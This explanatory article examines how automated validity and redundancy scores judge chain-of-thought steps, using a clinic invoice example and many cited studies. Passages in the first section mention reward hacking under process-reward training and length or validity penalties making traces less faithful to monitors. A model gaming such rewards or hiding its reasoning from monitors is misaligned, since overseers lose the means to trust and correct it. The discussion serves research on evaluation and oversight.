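# Optimising chains of thought against logic and redundancy scores: overfitting to the metric and losing useful repetition

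## What a reasoning trace is for and how it comes to be scored

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text in which a language model reasons before it gives its final answer. At first, users obtained traces by asking a model to think step by step. Developers of "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, now train them to write long traces unprompted, largely by rewarding correct final answers. These traces contain much restating, double-checking and backtracking, and there are too many for people to read, so developers score them automatically. A verification metric is an automatic score of all or part of a trace that developers use as a proxy for the quality of its reasoning. Common metrics estimate validity (whether a step is free of logical and arithmetic errors) or redundancy (whether a correct step adds nothing to the solution), or measure length.

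Most validity and redundancy scores apply to a step, usually a sentence or a paragraph, so researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at paragraph breaks and before sentences that open with words like "So", "Wait" or "Let me", then merges any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. By that rule, correct traces on a set of competition maths problems averaged about 21 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Other researchers score single tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) or merge neighbouring steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists the definition of a step among the field's difficulties. The definition affects what gets scored, since under the 12-word rule a short check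 is merged into the preceding step and isn't scored separately.

Steps also differ in kind. The categories in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) include arithmetic, self-checking, confirming a result and expressing uncertainty. Of these, only arithmetic obviously moves a calculation forward.

### Why developers score traces

The most obvious reason to shorten a trace is that every token takes computing time and energy, and the user waits while the model writes. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), removing the length penalty (the part of a training reward that falls as the trace gets longer) raised accuracy to 61.7%, but traces grew 40% longer and about a third of them hit the 4,096-token limit unfinished. A tight budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

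Scoring the reasoning can also reveal errors in solutions that reach the right answer. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) used an automatic evaluator to look for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers. Across ten maths models, an estimated 16.5% to 40.6% of these solutions had at least one faulty step, depending on the model. More accurate models did not reliably have a lower share. One model solved 31.0% of the problems and another 18.7%, but their shares were almost the same.

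Teams also score traces to train models. A team that trains a model on worked solutions needs a way to pick the good ones out of thousands of samples. A team that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, needs a way to assign that reward. Checking the final answer gives only one score for a long trace, and it requires an answer key. A process reward model learns to score each reasoning step, so it gives feedback throughout the trace. Liu and colleagues point out that it also works on problems without a key.

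### The clinic order

A small example makes it easier to see what such scores pick up. A clinic buys 3 boxes of 24 vials at $1.50 a vial, less 10%. Suppose that a model works out the bill like this:

1. Three boxes of 24 make 72 vials.
2. At $1.50 each, 72 vials cost $108.
3. The discount is $10.80.
4. The total is $97.20.
5. Check by another route: 72 × $1.35 = $97.20.
6. This assumes that the discount covers the whole order.

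Steps 5 and 6 are correct, but neither changes the answer. A redundancy score that measures only whether a step advances the solution will penalise both. Whether the penalty is fair depends on what the trace is for.

### Three uses of a trace

A trace helps the model compute the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and only the written text can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. The clinic order requires far fewer steps than that. A current model can very probably produce $97.20 without a trace, in which case steps 1 to 4 are as unnecessary for computing the answer as steps 5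 and 6.

It is less clear what the model takes from the text. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), models answered almost as well from a trace with its sentences shuffled as from the intact trace, across eight model configurations and three datasets. Shuffling the individual words did much more harm. The order of the argument apparently mattered little there, although the models were reading finished traces, not writing them.

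The order of the steps matters a great deal to a checker, which may be a person, a program, a second model or the same model a few lines later. Suppose the model had mistakenly written $10.08 in step 3. The total would come out at $97.92, and anyone who saw only that figure would have to redo the whole problem to find out that it was wrong. With the steps in sequence, the checker can go straight to the wrong one. Step 5 would also reveal an error within the trace, because the second method would still give $97.20 and the two totals would disagree.

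Step 6 offers no such protection against a slip in arithmetic. It helps a reader, in this case whoever pays the clinic's bills, because it states what the answer depends on. If the supplier takes 10% off the first box only, the clinic owes $104.40. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility (whether a human can follow the trace) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer), both of which such a reader needs. They do not penalise verbosity or wrong turns.

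Traces may also be read by monitors, automated systems that flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues are mainly interested in these readers. Customers and monitors may see different text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers callers the raw trace, a summary or no readable trace, while OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries. A caveat like step 6 could be missing from a summary but still reach a monitor that the developer runs on the original trace.

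A trace is less useful for all of this if it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the model's answer. A model that produced $97.20 in one go could write steps 1 to 4 afterwards, and they would look the same. Emmons and colleagues test on hard problems because on easy ones the trace may be an after-the-fact rationalisation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about 21.7% rely on the trace as an explanation, in pipelines or safety arguments that would fail if the trace were unfaithful. Barez and colleagues would still keep traces for communication and monitoring.

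### Redundant for whom?

A step can be useless to the model and necessary to someone else, so redundancy depends on the reader. Zhai and colleagues measured the difference using traces that had ended in the right answer. They cut each trace off after the first step, then after the second and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted everything after the earliest cut that gave the right answer as redundant. On the competition problems, 90.9% of the average Qwen3-30B-Thinking trace was redundant by this test, compared with 31.0% when an outside model, gpt-4o-mini, answered from the same cut traces. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-R1, at 69.0% and 58.2%.

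The clinic trace shows how such a gap arises. If the model can already answer after step 1, the other five of the six steps are redundant for the model, or 83%. An outside judge that needs to see the total worked out will count everything up to step 4 as necessary and only the last two steps as redundant, or 33%. The outside judge in the experiment was another language model, not a person. All the traces had ended correctly, so the test gives little weight to checks that matter when something goes wrong.

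Whole traces can also be useful for training a model but hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on several kinds of trace for questions about events that overlap in time. DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the best accuracy in three of the four. The researchers also asked groups of 25 people to rate each kind, and R1's traces came last on every measure of interpretability. Participants rated how easily they could follow each step without confusion, giving R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 and correct traces that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts 4.84. The algorithm's traces were among the least effective for training. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), found that training on incorrect traces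 sometimes worked better than training on correct ones. These results come from small models and a narrow kind of question, so they show that interpretability and usefulness for training can differ, but not how often they do.

Restating the question is a harder case, because researchers disagree about whether it helps the model. The evaluator that Xia and colleagues built gave high redundancy scores to one family of models largely because their solutions began by restating the problem. Yet Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that giving a model its prompt twice improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and worsened it significantly in none. They attribute this to models reading from left to right, which means the early words of a prompt can draw on the later ones only when the prompt is repeated.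 The benefit nearly vanished when the models reasoned step by step (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties), which they expected because a trace often opens by repeating the request. If they are right, the restatement that the evaluator counted as redundant helped the model in the same way as a second copy of the prompt.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), by contrast, treats copying from the prompt as a fault that training should remove. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, 20.0% to 43.7% of the short word sequences in seven models' traces also appeared in the prompt, and one model's share reached 70.8% at 64,000 tokens. It seems quite possible that both findings hold, and that repeating a two-line question helps while copying out pages of input does not. If so, a redundancy score that treats the two alike will score one of them wrongly.

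### Four ways of applying a score

How much a wrong score matters depends on what the developer does with it. The mildest use is only to report it. Emmons and colleagues recommend running their two measures as an evaluation before a model's release, and Xia and colleagues used their scores to compare models. In the clinic example, steps 5 and 6 would score poorly but remain in the trace. Reporting still creates some pressure, because developers may choose between models partly on the reported scores.

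Pruning means deleting steps from an existing trace because they score poorly. Deleting steps 5 and 6 leaves the answer at $97.20, but the reader loses a check and a caveat. Pruning doesn't change the model, so the model will write similar steps in future traces.

Gating means accepting or rejecting a step or a whole trace depending on whether its score passes a threshold. Xia and colleagues applied it to 10,000 solutions intended as training data, discarding any with a validity score below 0.5 or a redundancy score above 0.15. Only 56.7% remained. Their redundancy score for a solution is that of its most redundant step, so one line like step 5 can be enough to get the whole trace discarded, including four steps that nobody objected to. A model trained on the remaining solutions then picks up the preferences built into the score.

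The strongest pressure comes from making the score part of the training reward. The simplest case is a length penalty, which developers usually combine with a reward for accuracy (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Some designs are much blunter than others. The recipe in *FrogNano* (2026), for a small coding agent, gives a successful run full reward up to a set number of tokens and gradually less beyond it, and applies no length penalty to failed runs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting the reward for correct responses that contain many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". These words often open a self-checking step, and the developers exempt maths and reasoning answers in the model's thinking mode.

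Such exemptions exist because the measured quantity is a proxy that developers optimise in place of their actual goal. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a trace may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed, while a long trace may be padded or may contain an inference that the answer needs. Repetition is similarly ambiguous. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), the strictest repetition threshold was excessive because mathematical reasoning needs some natural repetition, such as restating variables.

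Pruning and gating can only work on text that a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model repeatedly produce new text and strengthens whatever scores well, even if it does so for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but may suffer from severe reward hacking when used as a training reward. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

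Korbak and colleagues list rewards for shorter traces and for valid steps among the direct pressures that might make a trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully, though they add that supervising the reasoning could also make it safer. The clinic's practical concern is that a redundancy penalty rewards the model for stopping at step 4 when the arithmetic is right, and a model that has learned to do this may well also stop there on an order where step 3 is wrong.

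## How automated scores judge the logic and redundancy of a step

How the developer computes redundancy determines whether step 5 of the clinic trace, the check by another route, is penalised. Some scores come from a model trained on human labels. Others come from cutting the trace short or looking for a shorter route through it. These methods often give different results for the same step.

### Classifying each step

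Xia and colleagues built the evaluator ReasonEval from a language model. They replaced the model's final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives the probabilities that a step is positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and helps to solve the problem, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong. They trained the model on PRM800K, a public dataset in which people had sorted about 800,000 steps from GPT-4's solutions to maths problems into the same three classes.

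ReasonEval takes in the question and the solution and gives the three probabilities at the last token of each step. Two scores follow:

- validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)
- redundancy = p(neutral)

Neutral steps count towards validity because a step can be pointless without being wrong. When Xia and colleagues left them out of the validity score, all seven versions of the evaluator became worse at finding faulty solutions. Many process reward models have no neutral class. Math-Shepherd, which learned from automatically generated labels, has only "correct" and "incorrect", so it cannot mark a step as correct but unnecessary.

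A whole solution's validity score is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy score is the highest redundancy of any step. The invented probabilities below show how this affects the clinic trace's scores.

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of vials | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 2. Full price | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
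| 3. Discount | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 4. Total | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5. Check | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 6. Assumption | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first four steps alone would give the solution a validity of 0.97 and a redundancy of 0.04. Adding the check lowers validity to 0.95 and raises redundancy to 0.80, above the 0.15 at which Xia and colleagues discarded training solutions.

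The drop in validity is small, but adding a correct step at the end can never raise validity. ReasonEval's underlying models process text from left to right, so adding step 5 doesn't change the scores of steps 1 to 4. The solution's validity is its lowest step score, so it either stays the same or falls to the score of the new step. Even a check with a perfect score of 1.00 would leave it at 0.97.

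The same holds when a check finds a real mistake. Suppose the model writes $10.08 for the discount and the classifier correctly gives step 3 a validity of 0.10. If step 5 then reveals the mistake and the model corrects it, the solution still scores 0.10, the same as if the model had stopped at the wrong total of $97.92.

Taking the minimum also penalises long traces, because every step is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If it wrongly put 1 correct step in 100 below the threshold, at random, a faultless trace of 21 steps, about DeepSeek-R1's average on competition maths, would fail 19% of the time. One of 62 steps, the average for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, would fail 46% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true figures would differ, but longer traces would still fail more often. Some researchers multiply the step scores instead, as Song, Su and colleagues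 did in *PRMBENCH* (2025) to rank whole solutions. Length then matters even more, because 21 steps that each score 0.98 give a product of 0.65, and 62 such steps give 0.29.

Averaging redundancy scores across steps would dilute the effect of a single neutral check, while taking the maximum preserves it. If a 20-step trace has one check scored 0.80 and 19 other steps scored 0.03, its average redundancy is 0.07 and its maximum is 0.80. Averaging also identified redundant solutions slightly better than the maximum in Xia and colleagues' tests. They attributed this to noise in the scores of single steps but kept the maximum, partly because they expected better models to reduce the noise.

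### Cutting the trace short

ReasonEval scores step 5 without seeing what comes after it. Truncation measures work with hindsight, which puts checks at a disadvantage.

Zhai and colleagues made models answer from only the opening steps of their own traces by inserting the marker that normally closes the reasoning. They defined redundancy as 1 − *k\**/*N*, where *N* is the number of steps in the trace and *k\** is the smallest number of opening steps after which the forced answer is right. They measured it in 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models, on grade-school and competition maths problems. Average redundancy was above 60% for every model on both problem sets. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median *k\** was 1, so at least half of the traces needed only their first step. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but even at the highest of five difficulty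 levels the averages ranged from 46.1% to 84.7%.

A *k\** of 1 is ambiguous. The definition always keeps at least one step, so it doesn't test whether the model could have answered with none. A model that could have answered straight from the question gets the same *k\** as one that needed its first step to solve the problem. The definition also uses the first correct answer, so a lucky guess after step 1 counts even if the model would have answered wrongly after step 2. In one example, a trace about seating people around a table had 141 steps and a *k\** of 1, so it was scored as 99.3% redundant. In another, a conversion between number bases, the model needed all 45 steps.

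The result also depends on which end of the trace the researcher cuts. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's traces, that was enough to recover the right answer every time. If redundancy were measured from the end in this way, the first 95% would count as redundant. The last few steps usually state the answer, so truncation measures where in the text a reader can find the answer rather than which steps the model needed to produce it. Zhai and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that their measure is about information and that a step scored as redundant may still have helped the model when it was written.

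They also tried deleting one step at a time, which changed the answer for only 0.9% of 8,507 steps on the competition problems and 4.1% of 3,042 on the grade-school ones. Part of the reason may be that some steps repeat what others contain. In the clinic trace, steps 4 and 5 both give the total, so this test would count each as dispensable, but deleting both would remove the total from the trace. A low share of critical steps therefore doesn't mean that a developer could delete all the others together.

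### Does a reward that ignores length cause overthinking?

Zhai and colleagues also use a simplified model to argue that redundancy follows from the way developers train reasoning models. In the model, a problem requires *K* successful advances. At each step the reasoner can attempt an advance, which succeeds with probability *p*, write an idle step that contributes nothing, or stop. When it stops, it earns a reward of 1 if it has made at least *K* advances and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many steps it took. They prove that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

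The proof starts from any strategy that stops after finitely many steps on average. If the strategy makes *M* attempts, the proof gives a probability of (1 − *p*)^*M* that all of them failed. This is always above zero, so a strategy that carried on would do better.

But a reasoner that can tell when it has succeeded can avoid this by attempting advances until the *K*th success and then stopping. It always earns the full reward and makes *K*/*p* attempts on average. For a problem that requires four advances with an 80% chance of success each, that is five attempts. The formula (1 − *p*)^*M* doesn't apply, because it requires the number of attempts to be independent of their outcomes, and this strategy stops only after *K* attempts have succeeded. The proof also can't exclude the strategy by assuming that the reasoner can't detect its own successes, because the better strategy constructed in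 the proof depends on detecting them too, since it continues whenever there have been fewer than *K*.

The theorem holds for a reasoner that cannot tell whether it has succeeded, but each further attempt then raises the chance of a right answer, so it is odd to call the extra attempts overthinking. For a reasoner that can tell, only a weaker claim holds, which is that a reward that ignores length gives it no reason either to avoid idle steps or to write them. That may be enough to explain why developers add length penalties, but it does not show that leaving them out inevitably produces long traces.

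### Text after the answer, and text that stands still

In *Reconsidering Overthinking*, Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025) find the first sentence in the trace that states the correct answer in the expected form, and count everything after it as "external" redundancy. The score is the share of the trace's tokens that come after that sentence. In the clinic trace, the correct answer first appears in step 4, so steps 5 and 6 are external redundancy. If all six steps were equally long, the score would be 33%.

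This score is more cautious than truncation because it counts only text after the first correct answer as external redundancy, so earlier wrong turns are not included. But it is sensitive to the order in which a model writes. If the trace opened with "The answer is probably $97.20" and then worked through the bill, nearly all of it would come after the first correct answer and count as redundant, including the calculation that justified the guess.

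Zhen and colleagues measure "internal" redundancy in the text before the first correct answer. They slide a window over the sentences and convert each window's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity between neighbouring windows, so text that keeps repeating the same thing scores high.

Some similarity is unavoidable, since consecutive steps of an argument share a subject. In the tests of different window sizes, each window also moved forward by half its length, so neighbouring windows shared about half their sentences. Zhen and colleagues warn that the score is relative and that developers shouldn't try to drive it to zero, because very low similarity may indicate jumps in the reasoning. Their evidence for the score is that DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than solutions by people and by GPT-4o, on 20 problems from each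 of three benchmarks. This evidence is rather indirect, because human solutions differ from R1's traces in many ways besides redundancy, and the comparison doesn't show that the high-scoring passages were ones a reader could do without.

### The shortest path through a trace

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns the trace into a graph, a network of steps joined by arrows. First, GPT-5 divides the text into steps, labels each one's role (such as inference, verification or correction) and finds the steps that state an answer. Each step then gets an arrow to the next, except those GPT-5 has labelled irrelevant. Some roles also create shortcuts. For instance, if a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut leads from the step before the error to the correction.

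The program lists all the routes from the start of the trace to a correct answer. GPT-5 checks them, shortest first, until it finds one whose steps are enough to derive the answer. Li and colleagues call this route the shortest effective path. The redundancy ratio is the share of steps not on it.

These rules count checks as redundant, whether they confirm a step or refute it. When a check confirms a step, a shortcut leads from the step before the check to the step after it, so the check drops out of the shortest path. When a check refutes a step, the shortcut starts before the refuted step and ends after the check, so both drop out. In the original clinic trace, the shortest path is steps 1 to 4 and the redundancy ratio is 33%. If the model instead got the discount wrong, the clinic would overpay by 72 cents unless the error was corrected. Suppose step 5 exposes the error and two new steps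 correct the discount and the total. The shortest path would then be steps 1 and 2 followed by the two corrections, and three of the seven steps (43%) would be redundant, including the check that exposed the error.

Li and colleagues ran the system on 21 models and 896 questions from maths, programming, science and general reasoning. Average redundancy ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. It is hard to know how much of this range is real, because redundancy is a ratio of steps, and that ratio is not comparable between models whose steps differ greatly in size. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4,160 tokens in about 11 steps, or nearly 400 tokens a step, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,313 tokens in about 150 steps, or 29 tokens a step. Some providers may have returned summaries instead of the raw traces, which would explain a gap like this.

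Li and colleagues ran the system three times on 2,688 traces and found that its outputs agreed 94.2% of the time. They also had GPT-5 rewrite the shortest paths with the final answer hidden and gave them back to the original models, which kept their answer accuracy in 95.1% of cases on average. They take this to mean that the paths preserve the core logic. But Zhai and colleagues found that a model can often answer from the first step of its own trace, so it could pass this test with a path that had lost much of the logic. Neither test compares the system's judgement with a person's view of which steps are redundant.

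### Translating steps into formal logic

Another way to judge a step's validity is to try to prove it. A formal checker translates each step into a logical or mathematical statement and passes it to a solver, a program that determines whether the statement follows from the earlier ones. Step 1 of the clinic trace becomes 3 × 24 = 72, which a solver can confirm with certainty. Steps 2 to 5 are just as easy to translate.

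The order neither proves nor contradicts the statement in step 6 that the discount covers all three boxes. A solver can accept the statement as an assumption or report that it does not follow, but it cannot determine whether the assumption is reasonable or worth pointing out to the clinic. Remarks such as "let me try another way" make no claim that a solver could test. Xia and colleagues also note that steps in complex mathematics problem sets are difficult to turn into structured forms because the logic is so intricate. A mistake in the translation carries over into the verdict, since the solver checks only the formal statement, not the model's original sentence.

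A solver is less helpful for judging redundancy. In logic, the premises already contain any valid conclusion, so the total in step 4 follows from the order just as surely as the check in step 5 does. Counting the total as progress and the check as repetition also requires some idea of what the trace is for.

### How accurate are the scores?

Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval on two sets of solutions. For validity, they asked undergraduates with a solid background in mathematics to label 159 solutions that reached the correct final answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step. For redundancy, they used 300 solutions from the test portion of PRM800K, half of which had redundant steps.

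The results are given as AUC, the probability that the evaluator gives a randomly chosen flawed solution a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect evaluator gets 1. The seven versions of ReasonEval scored between 0.80 and 0.91 for validity, but only between 0.63 and 0.66 for redundancy. At 0.65, the evaluator ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. It did somewhat better at locating single redundant steps, scoring 0.67 to 0.72, but still well below its 0.80 to 0.93 for wrong steps.

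Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy, which makes sense if a step can be redundant for one reader and not for another. A harder test is probably not the cause, since the redundancy solutions came from the same dataset as the training material, while the validity solutions were in an unfamiliar style. A bigger model did not help either, as the largest version, with 34 billion parameters, was the best at detecting invalid solutions and the worst at detecting redundant ones.

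Even the validity scores need some care, because Xia and colleagues chose the cut-off score partly by looking at hand checks. Some of the scores' agreement with those checks results from that choice. They used the scores to estimate what share of correct answers rested on a faulty step. The estimate was 29.8% for one model, where people found 29.2% by hand, and 31.3% for another, where people found 28.3%.

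Other methods did no better on redundancy. ROSCOE, an older set of scores that measures repetition by comparing embeddings, reached 0.53 to 0.54, barely above chance. This is a reason to test Zhen and colleagues' measure of internal redundancy against labelled steps, though it does not refute the measure, because they compare longer passages and use the result differently.

Song and colleagues' benchmark, PRMBench, covers more evaluators and more kinds of flaw. They started with entirely correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce a particular kind of flaw. The non-redundancy category has 758 of these solutions, with an average of 15 steps, two of them flawed. An evaluator labels each step, and its score combines how well it identifies the good steps with how well it identifies the bad ones. Random labels score 50.0 on the benchmark as a whole. The table compares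 non-redundancy with soundness, the group of categories that covers factual errors, contradictions and similar mistakes.

| Average score | Soundness | Non-redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84.3 | 80.2 |
| Proprietary language models | 70.5 | 64.6 |
| Open language models | 58.6 | 51.0 |
| Open process reward models | 60.0 | 50.5 |

Assuming that chance is about the same in every category, the open process reward models were no better than guessing at finding redundant steps. This comparison is partly unfair, because most of them were trained to judge correctness and a redundant step is correct. The 7-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval, which has a class for redundant steps, scored highest in the group at 61.0. Many of the models also strongly tended to accept steps. Over the whole benchmark, the same version of ReasonEval accepted 95.5% of the good steps but caught only 21.2% of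 the bad ones.

The human score is also less reliable than it looks. Three volunteers divided the nine categories between them and labelled 50 solutions in each, so the 80.2 appears to be one person's result. The benchmark's labels are imperfect too. Volunteers who inspected a tenth of the benchmark judged a little over 92% of GPT-4o's changes correct. The redundant steps GPT-4o inserted into clean solutions may not resemble the checks and restatements that a reasoning model produces on its own.

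All of these results are from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave part of PRMBench to four newer models: o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models labelled 67% to 77% of steps correctly in the simplicity group, which consists of redundancy and circular reasoning, and 70% to 84% in the soundness group. These percentages are not comparable with the scores in the table, and they make the models look better than they are because most steps in the benchmark are good. Based on the benchmark's average step counts, an evaluator that approved every step would be right about 81% of the time on simplicity and 86% on soundness, more often than any of the four models.

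The models still have some use, since an evaluator that approves everything never finds a flaw. The four models correctly picked out the first flawed step in 50% to 72% of the simplicity problems and 71% to 77% of the soundness problems, though they also raised many false alarms. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did as well on simplicity as on soundness, while the other three did clearly worse on simplicity. All four are small or inexpensive models, and larger ones may well do better.

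Ling and colleagues also tried telling the models the correct answer to each problem. It made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on simplicity, where step accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, an effect they describe as negligible. Not knowing the answer does not seem to be why these models have difficulty recognising redundant steps.

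## What a step that looks redundant can contribute

The clinic might want to keep steps 5 and 6 even though neither advances the solution. Step 5 is worth keeping if its check catches enough errors, and step 6 if whoever pays the bill doesn't already know the assumption it states.

### What a check can catch

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Now suppose the model checks every step, and finds and repairs 80% of the errors. The chance that a step is still wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a right answer rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%.

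Yet 96% of those checks change nothing, because the step was already right (95%) or the check missed the error (1%). A developer who examined the checks one at a time would judge almost all of them redundant, but deleting all the checks would raise the failure rate from about 10% to about 40%.

The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent and that checks raise no false alarms. False alarms matter a lot because there are many more right steps to spoil than wrong ones to repair. If the checks also spoiled 2% of the right steps, the chance of a right answer would be 75% instead of 90%. At a little over 4%, the checks would do as much harm as good. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a survey of research done with AI agents, cites experiments in which models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones and could not reliably correct their own reasoning without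 outside feedback. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models often fail to repair their reasoning without informative outside signals. That study came before developers began training models to write long traces full of checks, so current models may well do better.

A check is also useless if it repeats the original mistake, and the ten-step solution then still succeeds only 60% of the time. Step 5 of the clinic trace partly has this problem, because it starts from the same 72 vials as the original calculation. If the model had miscounted the vials in step 1, the two totals would agree but both would be wrong.

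### Judging checks in hindsight

Zhai and colleagues measured redundancy only in traces that ended in the right answer. To see how much that can matter, suppose a model totals 1,000 orders like the clinic's. It gets the first total wrong in 50 of them, and the check leads it to correct 40 of those, so 990 traces end correctly. In 950 of these, the total was already right before the check. A measure that counts everything after the first right answer as redundant would therefore count the check as redundant in 96% of correct traces. Yet removing the check from all 1,000 traces would raise the number of wrong bills from 10 to 50.

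The measure describes the 950 traces accurately, but using it as a rule for future traces is a mistake, because nobody knows in advance which orders the model will get wrong. A check that wasn't needed in one trace can still be worth keeping because it might catch an error in another. However, leaving out wrong answers can also make checks look better than they are. If a check turns a right total into a wrong one, the trace ends incorrectly and is left out of the sample, so the harm isn't counted.

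Some training methods build the same hindsight into the model. In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first removed wrong solutions from their training data. For some of the harder problems, they then looked for the earliest point at which a trace contained enough to derive the correct answer, cut the rest and added the sentence "Everything seems ok, let's move on." This was true in the training data because only correct solutions remained, but on a new problem the model might write it straight after a mistake. That risk may have been small on the problems they tested, since they report much shorter traces with no loss of performance.

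Other researchers also work backwards from the final answer but don't require it to be correct. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) lets the model finish, takes its final answer and searches for the earliest passage that contains it. This can locate the answer in a finished trace, but it can't determine partway through a trace whether another check would change the total the model has just written.

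### How often checking changes the answer

The best argument for removing checks comes from studies that include wrong answers. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, marked the first sentence in each trace that gave the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, and counted all the text after it as redundant. The redundant share was nearly 45% across four open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and six sets of maths problems. For the smallest model, it was 39.8% in traces with right answers and 42.5% in traces with wrong ones.

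So the models kept checking after wrong answers at least as much as after right ones, and to no effect. This is weaker evidence against checking than it seems, because any trace in which checking fixed a wrong answer would be counted among the correct ones. Comparing the first answer with the last avoids that problem. In the smallest model's traces on the MATH500 problem set, the two agreed 95.78% of the time, regardless of difficulty. Even if every change had been an improvement, checking after the first answer could have corrected only about 4% of the traces.

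Extra checking can also make a model lose an answer it has already found. Chang and colleagues looked at the smallest model's traces that hit a limit of 8,192 tokens before finishing. Averaged over four problem sets, 23.2% of these traces already contained the right answer, but the model kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

They distinguish process verification, which tests intermediate steps before the model has a complete answer, from outcome verification, which rechecks the model's answer. Their evidence concerns outcome verification, such as step 5 of the clinic trace, and they do not conclude that all verification is useless. Recalculating 10% of $108 before writing the total would be process verification, and their measure would not count it as redundant.

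Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found much the same in a wider range of models. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to locate every candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 426 to be correctly extracted. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

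A few percentage points of accuracy can still matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. Part of this loss may come from the small model that detected the first answer, since it could cut a trace off too early. But the checks also seem to have been weak, since letting the model continue removed at most about a fifth of the wrong answers. If checks repaired 20% of errors instead of 80%, the ten-step solution would succeed 66% of the time, not much better than the 60% without checks.

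Neither of these studies counts the effect of checks made before the first answer, where most of the checks in the ten-step calculation occur. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes rechecks of intermediate results and finds that about 85% to 95% confirm what the model had already written. It concludes that models often check too much. That may be true, but the confirmation rate alone doesn't establish it, because in the ten-step example 96% of the checks change nothing and the other 4% make a large difference. It seems quite possible that the first recheck of a result is worth its tokens while the fourth is not.

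*ReasoningFlow* (2026) looks at the minority of local checks that lead a model to correct a step explicitly. In one example, a model calculates the mass of a chemical group as 31, then recalculates and gets the correct value, 45. The original steps were correct 64% of the time, and the corrected versions 84% of the time. Models also used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Most of the original steps were apparently right, so the models must also have revised many that didn't need it, but on balance the revisions helped.

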